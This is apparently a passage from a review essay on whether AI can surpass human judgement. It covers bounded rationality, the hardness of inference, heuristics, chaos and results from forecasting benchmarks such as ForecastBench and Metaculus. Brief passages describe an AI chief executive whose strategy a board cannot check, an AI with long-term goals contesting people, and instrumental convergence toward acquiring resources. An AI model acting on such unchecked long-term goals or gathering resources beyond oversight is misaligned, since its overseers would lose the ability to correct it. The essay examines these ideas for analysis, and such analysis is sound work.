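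This can make a biased method the right one for a particular reasoner. Griffiths imagines someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette by sampling possible outcomes in her head. With one bullet in six chambers, if she samples three outcomes at their true frequency, she has a 58% chance of never thinking of the bullet. She would need 38 samples to be 99.9% sure of thinking of it. She would do better to sample disasters more often than they occur. She would then overestimate their probability, but she would be less likely to kill herself. A machine that can draw a million samples doesn't need this bias. The best method for a person can therefore differ from the best method for a machine, and the machine's method may give better results.

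### From "not optimal" to "not better than humans"

Put as simply as possible, the argument from bounded rationality is:

1. Every physical reasoner has limited information, time and computing power.
2. A reasoner with those limits cannot make optimal decisions.
3. Therefore AI cannot surpass human judgement.

The first premise is true. The second is too broad, because a limited reasoner can solve a small enough problem perfectly. For example, once someone has supplied the probabilities and values, anyone can work out by hand which option in the original geoengineering table has the highest expected value. But the second premise is plausible for large problems, and together the two premises support the conclusion that AI will not make optimal decisions about them.

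The limits on machines' rationality do not support the conclusion that AI will be no better than humans. The same argument would imply that a chess grandmaster cannot surpass a novice, because both have limited time and brainpower and neither plays perfectly.

The argument needs an extra premise, for example that human judgement is already about as good as a bounded reasoner's could be. This might be true of some decisions, as with the ten-second deadline, where the faster machine gains nothing. But someone would have to show it for the decisions in question, and Simon's theory gives no general reason to believe it. He described human efforts to be rational as at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the ideal. If human reasoning is that crude, there is probably room for improvement.

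Marwala (2018), in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, accepts that machines are bounded without concluding that they can't outdo people. He gives three reasons why machines can never be fully rational:

- Their information is incomplete.
- Their models are imperfect.
- In most practical problems, they cannot be sure that they have found the best option.

The last of these is like looking for the highest point in thick fog. On a single smooth hill, you can walk upwards until the ground stops rising and know that you are at the top. In a mountain range, the same method may leave you on one of the lower peaks. Most practical problems are more like the mountain range.

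Marwala nevertheless concludes that machines "can be more rational than humans". A person cannot make sense of data with 10,000 variables, while a machine can at least process them, and advances in technology keep extending the machine's limits. He calls this flexibly-bounded rationality.

Parts of Marwala's case are weak. He claims that a decision based on a wrong model cannot be rational, but a wrong model can still lead to the right choice. If the government's model gives the rains a 0.8 chance of holding and the true chance is 0.7, the government should still launch. He also assumes that faster processors make decisions more rational, but that depends on how the program uses the extra speed. Neither objection undermines his distinction between full and greater rationality. That distinction shows only that machines could be more rational than people.

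The comparison also has to be fair to both sides. Dariusz Jemielniak argues in a paper that AI makes organisations less rational. Przegalinska replies that he measures AI against an idealised picture of human judgement in organisations. Real organisations suppress doubts and fail to question their own assumptions, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in her inquiry into the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The argument from bounded rationality has a similar flaw, since it holds machines to a standard of perfection without holding people to any standard.

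None of this shows that a machine could find a better criterion. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the designer supplies the utility function and evaluates programs by their expected utility, so a bounded-optimal program is an example of applying a given criterion better. But bounded rationality doesn't rule out finding a better criterion. The people who devised maximin and expected utility were bounded reasoners, and they didn't have to solve every decision problem first.

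### Pilditch's possible worlds

A stronger version of the argument uses numbers. If a problem is so large that no computer could make any progress on it, the difference between human and machine capacity may hardly matter. Pilditch gives the most detailed calculation of this kind.

He imagines a policymaker who wants to protect a country against the risks of AI. He simplifies the problem to three variables: the level of computing hardware, the regulatory policy and the rate of AI development. Each can take ten values. He calculates that there are 10^((10 × 10) + 10 + 10), or 10^120, possible worlds. A computer that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 3 × 10^94 years.

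A few pages later, Pilditch gives a general formula for the number of possible worlds, which multiplies together the number of values each variable can take. His example has 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, possible worlds. The same computer would get through them in a quadrillionth of a second.

He notes that the formula assumes the variables are independent, but this doesn't explain the gap. If hardware affects the rate of AI development, some of the 1,000 combinations become more likely and others less likely, but there are still at most 1,000.

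The larger figure appears to count candidate models instead of worlds. A table with one entry for each of the 100 combinations of hardware and policy, plus ten for hardware alone and ten for policy alone, has 120 entries. If each entry can take any of ten values, there are 10^120 ways to fill in the table, and each is a different theory of how hardware and policy affect AI development.

Not knowing which theory is right is a serious problem, but solving it doesn't require checking the theories one at a time. If a researcher had 30 observations of the rate of development for each of the 100 combinations, she could estimate the 100 entries separately from those 3,000 observations, without listing the 10^100 ways of filling them in. But the world has only one history of AI development, and most of the combinations have never occurred, so she lacks the evidence she needs, and a faster computer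 would not supply it.

Pilditch is still right that the number of possible worlds grows very quickly as variables are added. He says real problems can easily have ten times as many variables as his example. Even by his smaller formula, 30 variables with ten values each give 10^30 worlds, which his computer would need about 32,000 years to check. Exhaustive search is therefore impossible for many real problems, though it is trivial for his example.

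Chess suggests that this need not matter much. The mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games is also about 10^120, yet the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Neither player examined more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities. According to Griffiths, Kasparov could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, using about as much energy as a light bulb, while Deep Blue evaluated vastly more moves and used far more energy.

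Simon had measured how much a good search method can reduce the number of possibilities to examine. He took two positions from the middle of a chess game and looked sixteen moves ahead, eight for each side, which gave about 10^24 legal sequences. By looking for moves that led to clearly winning positions, and then checking the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100. Pilditch himself mentions a sampling method that has led to progress on problems of this kind.

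The chess example shows that an astronomical number of possibilities is not enough to prevent machines from surpassing people at policymaking. It doesn't show that they will, because policymaking lacks the fixed rules, definite results and unlimited practice games of chess.

### What the hardness results prove

Pilditch also relies on theorems about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. In a simple network for geoengineering, the dose of particles might affect the monsoon, and the monsoon and irrigation might both affect the harvest. Each variable comes with a table of its probabilities, given the variables that directly affect it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete combination:

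P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its direct causes) × P(x₂ | its direct causes) × … × P(xₙ | its direct causes)

Inference means using the network to answer a question, such as how likely it is that the monsoon weakened, given that the harvest failed. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations of values. If each variable has at most three direct causes, 240 probabilities are enough to describe the network, but it is hard to get an answer from them without going through the billion combinations.

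Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. This means that a method that could do it quickly for every network could also quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

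*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains why the result holds. A Bayesian network can encode a type of logic puzzle that asks for yes-or-no answers satisfying a list of conditions. One way to encode it is to represent each answer by a coin toss, then add a variable for each condition and a final variable that is true only if every condition holds. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the final variable has a probability above zero. So anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly, and this type of puzzle is one of the hardest problems in NP.

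Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too, so the problem remains even if policymakers don't need exact answers. As Huggins explains, this is true whether the estimate has to be within a fixed distance of the right answer, such as 0.1, or within a fixed percentage of it. Random sampling doesn't get around the problem in general, unless something most complexity theorists believe is false. This is partly because the evidence may be very improbable. If only one simulated world in a trillion matches what the policymaker has observed, nearly all the samples are useless.

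These theorems concern the worst case, so they imply that no method is likely to be fast on every network but don't establish how hard any particular network is. Efficient methods for some special classes of network already existed when Cooper published his proof, and he recommended that researchers work on special cases, average cases and approximations. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* describes one such method, which finds the parts of a network that most hinder sampling and breaks them up.

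In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) went on to present an approximation algorithm that is efficient if the network contains no extreme probabilities. Roughly, changing a variable's direct causes must not multiply the probability of any of its values by too much. If the chance of a failed harvest is 10% in the best conditions and 60% in the worst, the ratio is 6, which is small enough. If good conditions reduce the chance to one in a million, the ratio is 600,000, and the algorithm may become very slow. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from determinism. Inference is manageable while the links between variables are noisy, and becomes hard when they are nearly certain, as they are in a logic puzzle.

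This is encouraging for policy problems, because many of their links, though not all, are noisy. In Pilditch's example, hardware cannot run without energy, so the probability that it does is zero. A realistic model would probably contain both kinds of link, and whether approximation is fast enough would depend on the model.

Whether a fast method exists also depends on the question. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence remains NP-hard, even to approximate, when the network has no probabilities close to 0 or 1. A government could therefore have a fast way to estimate how likely the monsoon is to have weakened, but no fast way to find the most likely complete account of why the harvest failed.

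The hardness results apply to people too, unless brains can do something that computers can't, but a computer's limit is far higher. Suppose a person checks one combination of yes-or-no variables per second, without sleeping. In a day she can check every combination of 16 variables. A computer that checks 10^18 combinations per second can check every combination of 76 in the same time. Neither could check every combination of 200 in a day, and making the computer a thousand times faster would add only about ten variables to its limit.

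A government department with its own supercomputer would match that performance, and a well-run institution is the right benchmark for better application. The theorems don't rule out an AI system surpassing the department, but the system would have to find better shortcuts or make better choices about what to omit.

Pilditch sometimes conflates computational difficulty with deep uncertainty, as when he describes NP-hardness as an issue that deep uncertainty raises. The hardness results concern how long it takes to calculate an answer when the whole network is known, including every probability. Under deep uncertainty, the policymaker doesn't know what the network or the probabilities should be. The geoengineering table is deeply uncertain but easy to calculate, and chess is very hard to calculate even though it involves no uncertainty.

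Pilditch still accepts that machines could surpass people, and thinks this especially feasible if developers borrow from methods such as robust decision making. He treats whether current systems can do so as an empirical question. His main concern, which doesn't depend on the figure of 10^120, is that organisations will trust AI with important decisions before anyone has checked how well it makes them. He expects advanced systems to outperform people where success depends on computing power, and to have a smaller advantage where deep uncertainty limits how accurate anyone can be.

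## When more computing power does not help

More computing power improves a decision only if calculation was the obstacle. A policymaker may have too little data to justify an elaborate calculation, or may need to know something that nobody could work out in advance. A machine would have the same problems, because neither comes from the limits of the human brain.

### Simple rules and scarce data

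Simon's house seller followed a simple rule and lost about 2% compared with the optimal seller. That fits the usual view that people use heuristics to save effort at some loss of accuracy. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, by Parpart, Jones and Love, describes a stronger claim by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues. They hold that a simple rule can be more accurate than a model that uses all the available information, and that people would then gain nothing from the complex model even if it took no effort to use. Psychologists call such results less-is-more effects.

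The usual explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains when you average a method's estimates over many samples. Variance is how much the estimates jump around from one sample to the next. For an estimate of a fixed quantity:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a new seed raises the yield of a field by 3 sacks, and a ministry has results from five trial fields. Soil, pests and luck make the results vary from field to field with a standard deviation of 10 sacks. An analyst who averages the five results has no bias, so her expected squared error is the variance of her estimate, 10²/5 = 20. An official who ignores the trial and assumes the seed makes no difference has a bias of 3 and no variance, so her expected squared error is 3² = 9. The official's estimate is certainly wrong, but its expected squared error is less than half the analyst's.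 With 20 trial fields, the analyst's expected squared error falls to 5 and she does better. The two errors are equal at about 11 fields.

A faster computer would not help the analyst, because averaging five numbers is already trivial. She needs data from more fields. Complex models make the problem worse, because they have to estimate many quantities from the same data and so fit chance patterns in the sample.

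Investment is a well-studied case. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out the best mix of assets for an investor who cares only about the average and variance of her returns. His method requires estimates of each asset's expected return and of how the assets move together. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising models, many of them designed to cope with errors in these estimates, with the rule of dividing money equally among all the assets. It used seven datasets and judged each strategy on returns that the strategy had not used for estimation.

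None of the 14 models was consistently better than dividing the money equally among the assets on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (return above a risk-free investment, divided by volatility), the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, gives an example of how optimisation can go wrong. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is split equally between them. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the optimal weights become 635% and −535%. To follow them, she would have to borrow and sell an amount of the second asset worth more than five times her wealth, then use the proceeds to buy more of the first.

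The investor estimates this portfolio's expected return at about 14.4%, but its true expected return is still 8%. Its volatility is about 26%, compared with 20% for an equal split. Her arithmetic is correct, but the method bases the portfolio on the most profitable difference between the assets in her figures, which is her estimation error.

For assets resembling US stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimising models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data. Optimisation should do better when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than equal division.

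The finding has held up reasonably well. Gelmini (2024) replicated the study and found that changing the length of the record or the holding period was not enough to beat equal division systematically. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, think the original finding raises a serious question about the value of investment theory, and list many later attempts to deal with estimation risk.

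None of this favours human judgement, though. People designed the 14 models that failed to beat equal division, and equal division itself requires no judgement. DeMiguel and colleagues use it as a benchmark that a cleverer method ought to beat, and don't recommend it as a strategy.

### Heuristics as strong assumptions

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics often do well but deny that this is because they ignore information. They illustrate two heuristics with a football match between Germany and England. Someone predicting the winner might look at league position, the last result between the teams, recent goals and who is playing at home. The first heuristic, tallying, counts how many of these cues favour each team. The second, take-the-best, uses only the most reliable cue on which the teams differ. Linear regression uses all the cues and estimates a weight for each.

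On a dataset of house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 cases, and worse when both learned from 100. This is expected from the trade-off between bias and variance.

Parpart and colleagues prove that both heuristics are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts from a prior (her beliefs before seeing the data) and revises it using the evidence. The official who assumed that the seed makes no difference was in effect using an infinitely strong prior, which no evidence could shift, while the analyst was in effect using no prior. Someone who expected seeds like this to change yields by around 3 sacks, up or down, would give the trial result a weight of 9/(9 + 20), or about 0.31, and the assumption of no effect the remaining 0.69. Her expected squared error would be about 6.2, lower than the official's 9 and the analyst's 20.

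Parpart and colleagues used a similar construction for tallying. They took a form of regression and added a prior that pulls the weight of every cue towards zero. As they strengthened the prior, the weights shrank and became equal. Only the relative weights affect which option the model picks, so at the extreme it simply counts cues, regardless of the data. They tested models across the whole range of prior strengths on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. A prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions on every dataset and at every sample size.

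In this test, the researchers gave all the models the direction of each cue, for example that a higher league position favours a team. With that help, even ordinary regression beat tallying. The less-is-more effect reappeared when the models had to learn the directions from the data.

So a machine can gain any advantage the heuristic has by adopting the same strong prior. It can also adopt a weaker prior that makes some use of the evidence, and test different strengths on past cases to see which predicts best. These all count as better beliefs, because the standard of accuracy stays the same.

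However, more information is guaranteed not to hurt only if the prior suits the environment. A prior about house prices can be checked against many past cases, but geoengineering has none at the relevant scale, and the advisers' dispute is partly about which prior is right. A machine could carry out the Bayesian calculation perfectly and still do worse than a crude rule, and nobody would find out until later.

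### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. An intelligence with very slightly imperfect measurements could be much worse at predicting the future.

A simple example is a world whose entire state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the number by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point, so 0.3947… becomes 0.947… and then 0.47…. A forecaster knows this rule exactly but can measure the starting value to only a limited number of decimal places.

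| Step | True state | Forecast from 4 measured digits | Forecast from 7 measured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3947162805… | 0.3947 | 0.3947162 |
| 1 | 0.947162805… | 0.947 | 0.947162 |
| 3 | 0.7162805… | 0.7 | 0.7162 |
| 4 | 0.162805… | Nothing | 0.162 |
| 6 | 0.2805… | Nothing | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.805… | Nothing | Nothing |

Each step makes the error ten times larger. A thousandfold better measurement adds three digits, and three digits last for three more steps. In general:

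number of useful steps = log₁₀(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

To forecast 100 steps ahead, the forecaster would need to measure the starting state to 100 digits, and no physical instrument comes close to that precision. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the calculation is already easy. Chaos differs in this way from the computational hardness of large networks, where all the information is available but computing the answer takes too long.

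One reason chaos restricts foresight less than it might seem to is that averages can remain predictable when individual events do not. For almost any starting number, the state of this simple system will be above 0.9 about a tenth of the time in the long run, and the forecaster can say so without measuring anything. Likewise, a government considering geoengineering needs to know whether the monsoon will fail more often, not whether it will rain in Mumbai on a particular day in 2060. Predicting how often the monsoon will fail may still be very hard, because the particles could change the averages themselves, but the chaos of daily weather does not make it impossible.

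The other reason is that a decider can often act again. Suppose an agent wants to keep the number close to 0.5555…, which the law leaves unchanged. If it measures four digits at every step and can push the number up or down by about a thousandth, it can keep the number within about a thousandth of its target indefinitely. Without the pushes, it could not predict the number beyond three steps. The small geoengineering programme that stops at the first sign of trouble also replaces a long forecast with monitoring and correction, which is not possible when a decision cannot be reversed.

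### Predictions that change the outcome

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict because people act on them. If a respected institution announces that a bank will collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the collapse about. A warning of food shortages can prevent them by encouraging farmers to store grain.

A forecaster who understands how people will react to a forecast can sometimes account for their reaction. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 60% if the government publishes no forecast, and for every ten percentage points in a published forecast, farmers store enough grain to cut the chance by five points. A forecast of 60% would cut the chance to 30%, so it would be too high. A forecast of 40% would cut the chance to 40%, so it would be accurate. Greater intelligence could help here, because the forecaster has to model the public as well as the harvest.

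In other cases, no public forecast can be accurate. If everyone stays away from a beach when officials forecast crowds, and everyone goes when they forecast an empty beach, either forecast will be false. The officials could predict the crowd correctly only if they kept their forecast private.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, even against a superintelligent opponent, unless that opponent finds a flaw in the source of randomness. Machines may make some of these problems harder for one another, too. For example, a method for predicting share prices stops being profitable once enough other investors use it.

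### The ceiling and the distance to it

Chaos and self-defeating predictions limit how well anyone can do, but the existence of a limit is little evidence of how close people are to it. People have already reached the limit in noughts and crosses, where a careful player never loses, and in calling a fair coin toss, where nobody can expect to be right more than half the time. A more intelligent player has no advantage in either. In chess, by contrast, people turned out to be far below what was possible.

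A machine can have a large advantage over people even when the best possible accuracy is low. Suppose that guessing is right 50% of the time on some type of yes-or-no question, the best human forecaster is right 52% of the time, and the best possible forecaster is right 60% of the time. Over 1,000 even-money bets of $1, the human can expect to make $40. A machine that is right 58% of the time can expect to make $160, four times as much, although it is still wrong on 42% of the questions. On another type of question, the best human might be right 94% of the time and the best possible forecaster 95%. A machine could then raise the expected profit from $880 to at most $900, even though the limit on accuracy is much higher.

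Someone arguing that AI cannot surpass human judgement needs evidence about how close human judgement is to the best possible performance. This evidence is hard to get because people can observe only the best performance so far.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives one of the fuller arguments that AI has little room to surpass human judgement in long-term strategy. Both are computer scientists who expect AI to exceed human performance in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, so some of what they say about training methods has dated, but their main argument does not depend on those details.

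They argue that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage fades at longer range until a simple baseline does just as well. They think macroeconomic forecasting follows the same pattern. They also cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to concentrate on moderately difficult questions, because simple rules are enough for easy ones and effort is wasted on impenetrable ones. In their view, running a country or a large company involves many decisions beyond the range where such skill is useful.

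Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation in terms people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy too complex for anyone to summarise, so the board has to trust it for years before seeing the benefit. They find the adviser plausible but see little evidence that such complex strategies would succeed in an unpredictable world. They are interested in the contest between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools of their own.

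Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored about 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. They say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

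Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the essay was also posted, objected that this doesn't follow, because companies select for other traits as well. Suppose, as a simple model, that success depends equally on sixteen unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that companies appoint the 0.1% of people with the highest total scores. Their average intelligence would be about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though extra intelligence always helps in this model.

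In the same model, a candidate who was average in the other fifteen traits could match the typical appointee by being about 13.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. No human comes close to that, but a machine might, if the scale is still meaningful that far from the mean. Barak conceded in the comments that something new could happen at extreme levels of intelligence, but said there was no evidence for it. That is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that superhuman strategists are possible, but the Swedish scores provide little evidence about whether they are.

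Other commenters questioned the argument from chaos. They argued that some long-run processes have not settled into noise, since wealth and technology have grown for a very long time, and that a strategist can plan to acquire both without foreseeing particular events. Barak answered that a long-run forecast has a predictable part, which a simple baseline captures, and a chaotic part, which no one can predict, so sophistication adds little to either. This may be right about forecasting, but it is less convincing about strategy, because two people can agree that technology will improve and still differ greatly in their ability to invent new technology.

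Another objection was that a small lead can decide a contest. A general who can predict the weather one day further ahead than the enemy may win the battle, even though both are equally ignorant about next month. One commenter complained that the argument proves too much, since it suggests that no differences in long-term planning ability matter. A reader of the original blog post pointed out that a machine has to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

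Barak and Edelman show that the accuracy of weather forecasts drops sharply as the horizon lengthens, but also that it has improved significantly with technology. The atmosphere has always been chaotic, so earlier forecasters must have been well below the highest accuracy that chaos allows. Today's strategists could also be well below the limit in their own field.

In a reply collected in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak says the question is how performance changes as the horizon grows. If the returns to intelligence fall quickly, people with good tools should keep up with a more intelligent machine. But Barak and Edelman's own chess example shows that a person working with a program can stop adding anything. Teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program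 that learned without hand-designed knowledge of the game, and they presume the person would now be unnecessary.

### Whether a smarter agent escapes unawareness

Unawareness is a different limit from the difficulty of forecasting a known event, because the decider has not thought of the event at all. Greater intelligence should help with this to some extent. A machine that has read the whole literature on volcanoes, crops and ocean currents could warn the government about side effects that no single adviser would think of.

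Suppose such a machine reduces the probability of the "??" column in the geoengineering example from 0.1 to 0.02. Launching then has an expected value of 0.98 × 52 + 0.02 × v, or about 51 + 0.02v, where v is still the value of launching if something unforeseen happens. Launching now beats waiting as long as v is above about −548, whereas the threshold was −68 when the probability was 0.1. The government can tolerate much worse surprises, but it knows no more than before about how bad they could be.

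A machine can't confirm that its list of possibilities is complete. A search may turn up nothing new because nothing is missing, or because the missing item requires a concept nobody has thought of or an experiment nobody has run. A more capable machine also has more options. It might propose climate interventions that no human had considered, each with its own side effects, so its list could grow without much reduction in what the list leaves out.

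The problem is most severe for an agent that cares about all the consequences of its actions. DiGiovanni's argument that people are clueless about such consequences needs only the premise that the agent's picture of what might happen is too coarse, and it does not mention any specifically human weakness. A forum comment on his work, *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, asks whether a realistic, impartial paperclip maximiser should be clueless too. The paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and "impartial" means that it cares equally about paperclips everywhere and at all times.

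The comment leaves the question open but calls a positive answer very pessimistic. A positive answer would conflict with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to survive, learn and acquire resources. If the maximiser were clueless about everything, it would have no justification for preferring a steelworks to a bonfire, or for learning anything about metal.

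The commenter's main example is learning, because it seems strange that a clueless agent would not be justified even in trying to become less clueless. DiGiovanni answers that learning has side effects too. Someone who spends an afternoon thinking about how to handle unawareness may later think of different strategies and choose a worse one. The commenter replies that this can happen in any field, that people still combine learning with rest and staying alive in ways that beat acting at random, and that nobody has explained why impartial goals should be so different.

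It also acknowledges that learning can be awkward for an agent with imprecise probabilities, because new information can widen a range of probabilities instead of narrowing it. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose an agent is about to bet on a fair coin that someone has already tossed. It will win $110 on heads and lose $100 on tails, so the expected value is $5 and it should accept. The agent's probability that a certain monsoon model is right ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A friend who has seen the coin and knows whether the model is right offers to say whether the claims "the coin landed heads" and "the model is right" match (both true or both false) or differ.

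Whatever the friend answers, the agent's probability for heads widens from 0.5 to a range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent judges bets by their lowest expected value, which is now 0.3 × 110 − 0.7 × 100 = −37, it will refuse the bet. It can foresee this, so it would pay a dollar to stop the friend from speaking. More intelligence would only help it reach that decision sooner.

Examples like this show that free information is not always welcome under imprecise probabilities, but they don't show that learning is usually unwise. If the maximiser survives for a thousand years, it will, unlike Mogensen's donor, see some of the distant results of its actions and be able to correct its mistakes. This makes building up knowledge and resources easier to justify for the maximiser than for the donor. It solves only part of the problem, because the maximiser can still make irreversible mistakes and may face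 rivals as intelligent as itself, whose plans it has failed to imagine.

A real paperclip maximiser might always prefer some action, however little it knew, because its designers could give it a single probability function and the rule of maximising expected value. DiGiovanni and his critics disagree about whether such preferences would be justified, and the maximiser's success at making paperclips over the next decade would not show who was right about the next million years.

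## How AI and human judgement compare when they are measured

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with statistical formulas long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as which patients would recover. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

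The formulas did better partly because they were consistent, whereas people often give different answers to the same question on different days. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites this as a main lesson of Meehl's work and a reason to expect language models to judge well. Inconsistency adds variance to a judge's error, just as scarce data did in the seed trial. If a doctor's estimates for a patient are 2 days too high on average and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3, her expected squared error is 13. A formula that always gave her average answer would have a squared error of 4.

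### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, gives an example in which AI did much better than people. The question was whether youth unemployment in China would be above 18% in August 2024. Professional forecasters put the chance at 6% and AI systems put it at 62%. It was above 18%, so the scores were:

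professionals: (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88

AI systems: (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14

If unemployment had stayed lower, the professionals would have scored 0.004 and the AI systems 0.38. One question is very little evidence of who is better, because events with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, then on average:

expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is smallest when she reports what she believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. The second term is outside her control, so even a perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Comparing two forecasters who answered different questions is therefore misleading unless someone adjusts for difficulty.

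There are also reasonable alternatives to the Brier score. Metaculus's tournaments use the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster had given them 5% and 95%, and another had given 32% to each. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.453 against 0.462, but the second scores much better under the logarithmic rule. The organisers have to choose a rule before anyone competes, and they can't determine which one to use from forecasting data, however much they have.

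### Language models against superforecasters

Early results were poor for AI. Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 participants. Its forecasts were significantly less accurate than the median human forecast, and not significantly different from answering 50% every time. In 2024 Pilditch wrote that there was no positive evidence of AI reasoning better than people under uncertainty, but that is now out of date for short-range forecasting.

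ForecastBench is a continuing test in which AI systems answer 500 questions per round about future events. According to Epoch AI, half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are "dataset" questions that software generates from sources such as share prices.

The human figures in *ForecastBench* (2024) come from a single exercise in July 2024. 500 members of the public answered 20 random questions each, and 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, answered at least 20 each. The superforecasters could read one another's forecasts and reasons. The benchmark uses the median forecast of each group.

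The machines caught up quickly. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). The benchmark has since moved to the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score adjusted for difficulty))

In April 2026, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but does not show it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters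 on market questions.

Scores on market questions depend heavily on what information the forecasters had. Each question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, which the superforecasters also saw. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, that copying that price in August would have scored 70.9 on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None demonstrably beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, which is hardly better than guessing, and 68.1 with it.

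The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the drop to a harder pool of market questions, which shifted the scale. The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI system is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, and it went from 4.5 points in the superforecasters' favour to 1 point in the AI's.

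That lead rests on little human data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and AI systems have since answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the 2024 exercise rushed the superforecasters and did not organise them into teams, which is how they forecast best. About eight people answered each question, while the firm would normally use at least 16. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is fair if AI should be compared with the best pooled human judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with age and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

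### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its paid professionals ("Pros") and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. A team of ten Pros faced the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions about topics such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so a bot could not be selected for being lucky on these 99. The Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots.

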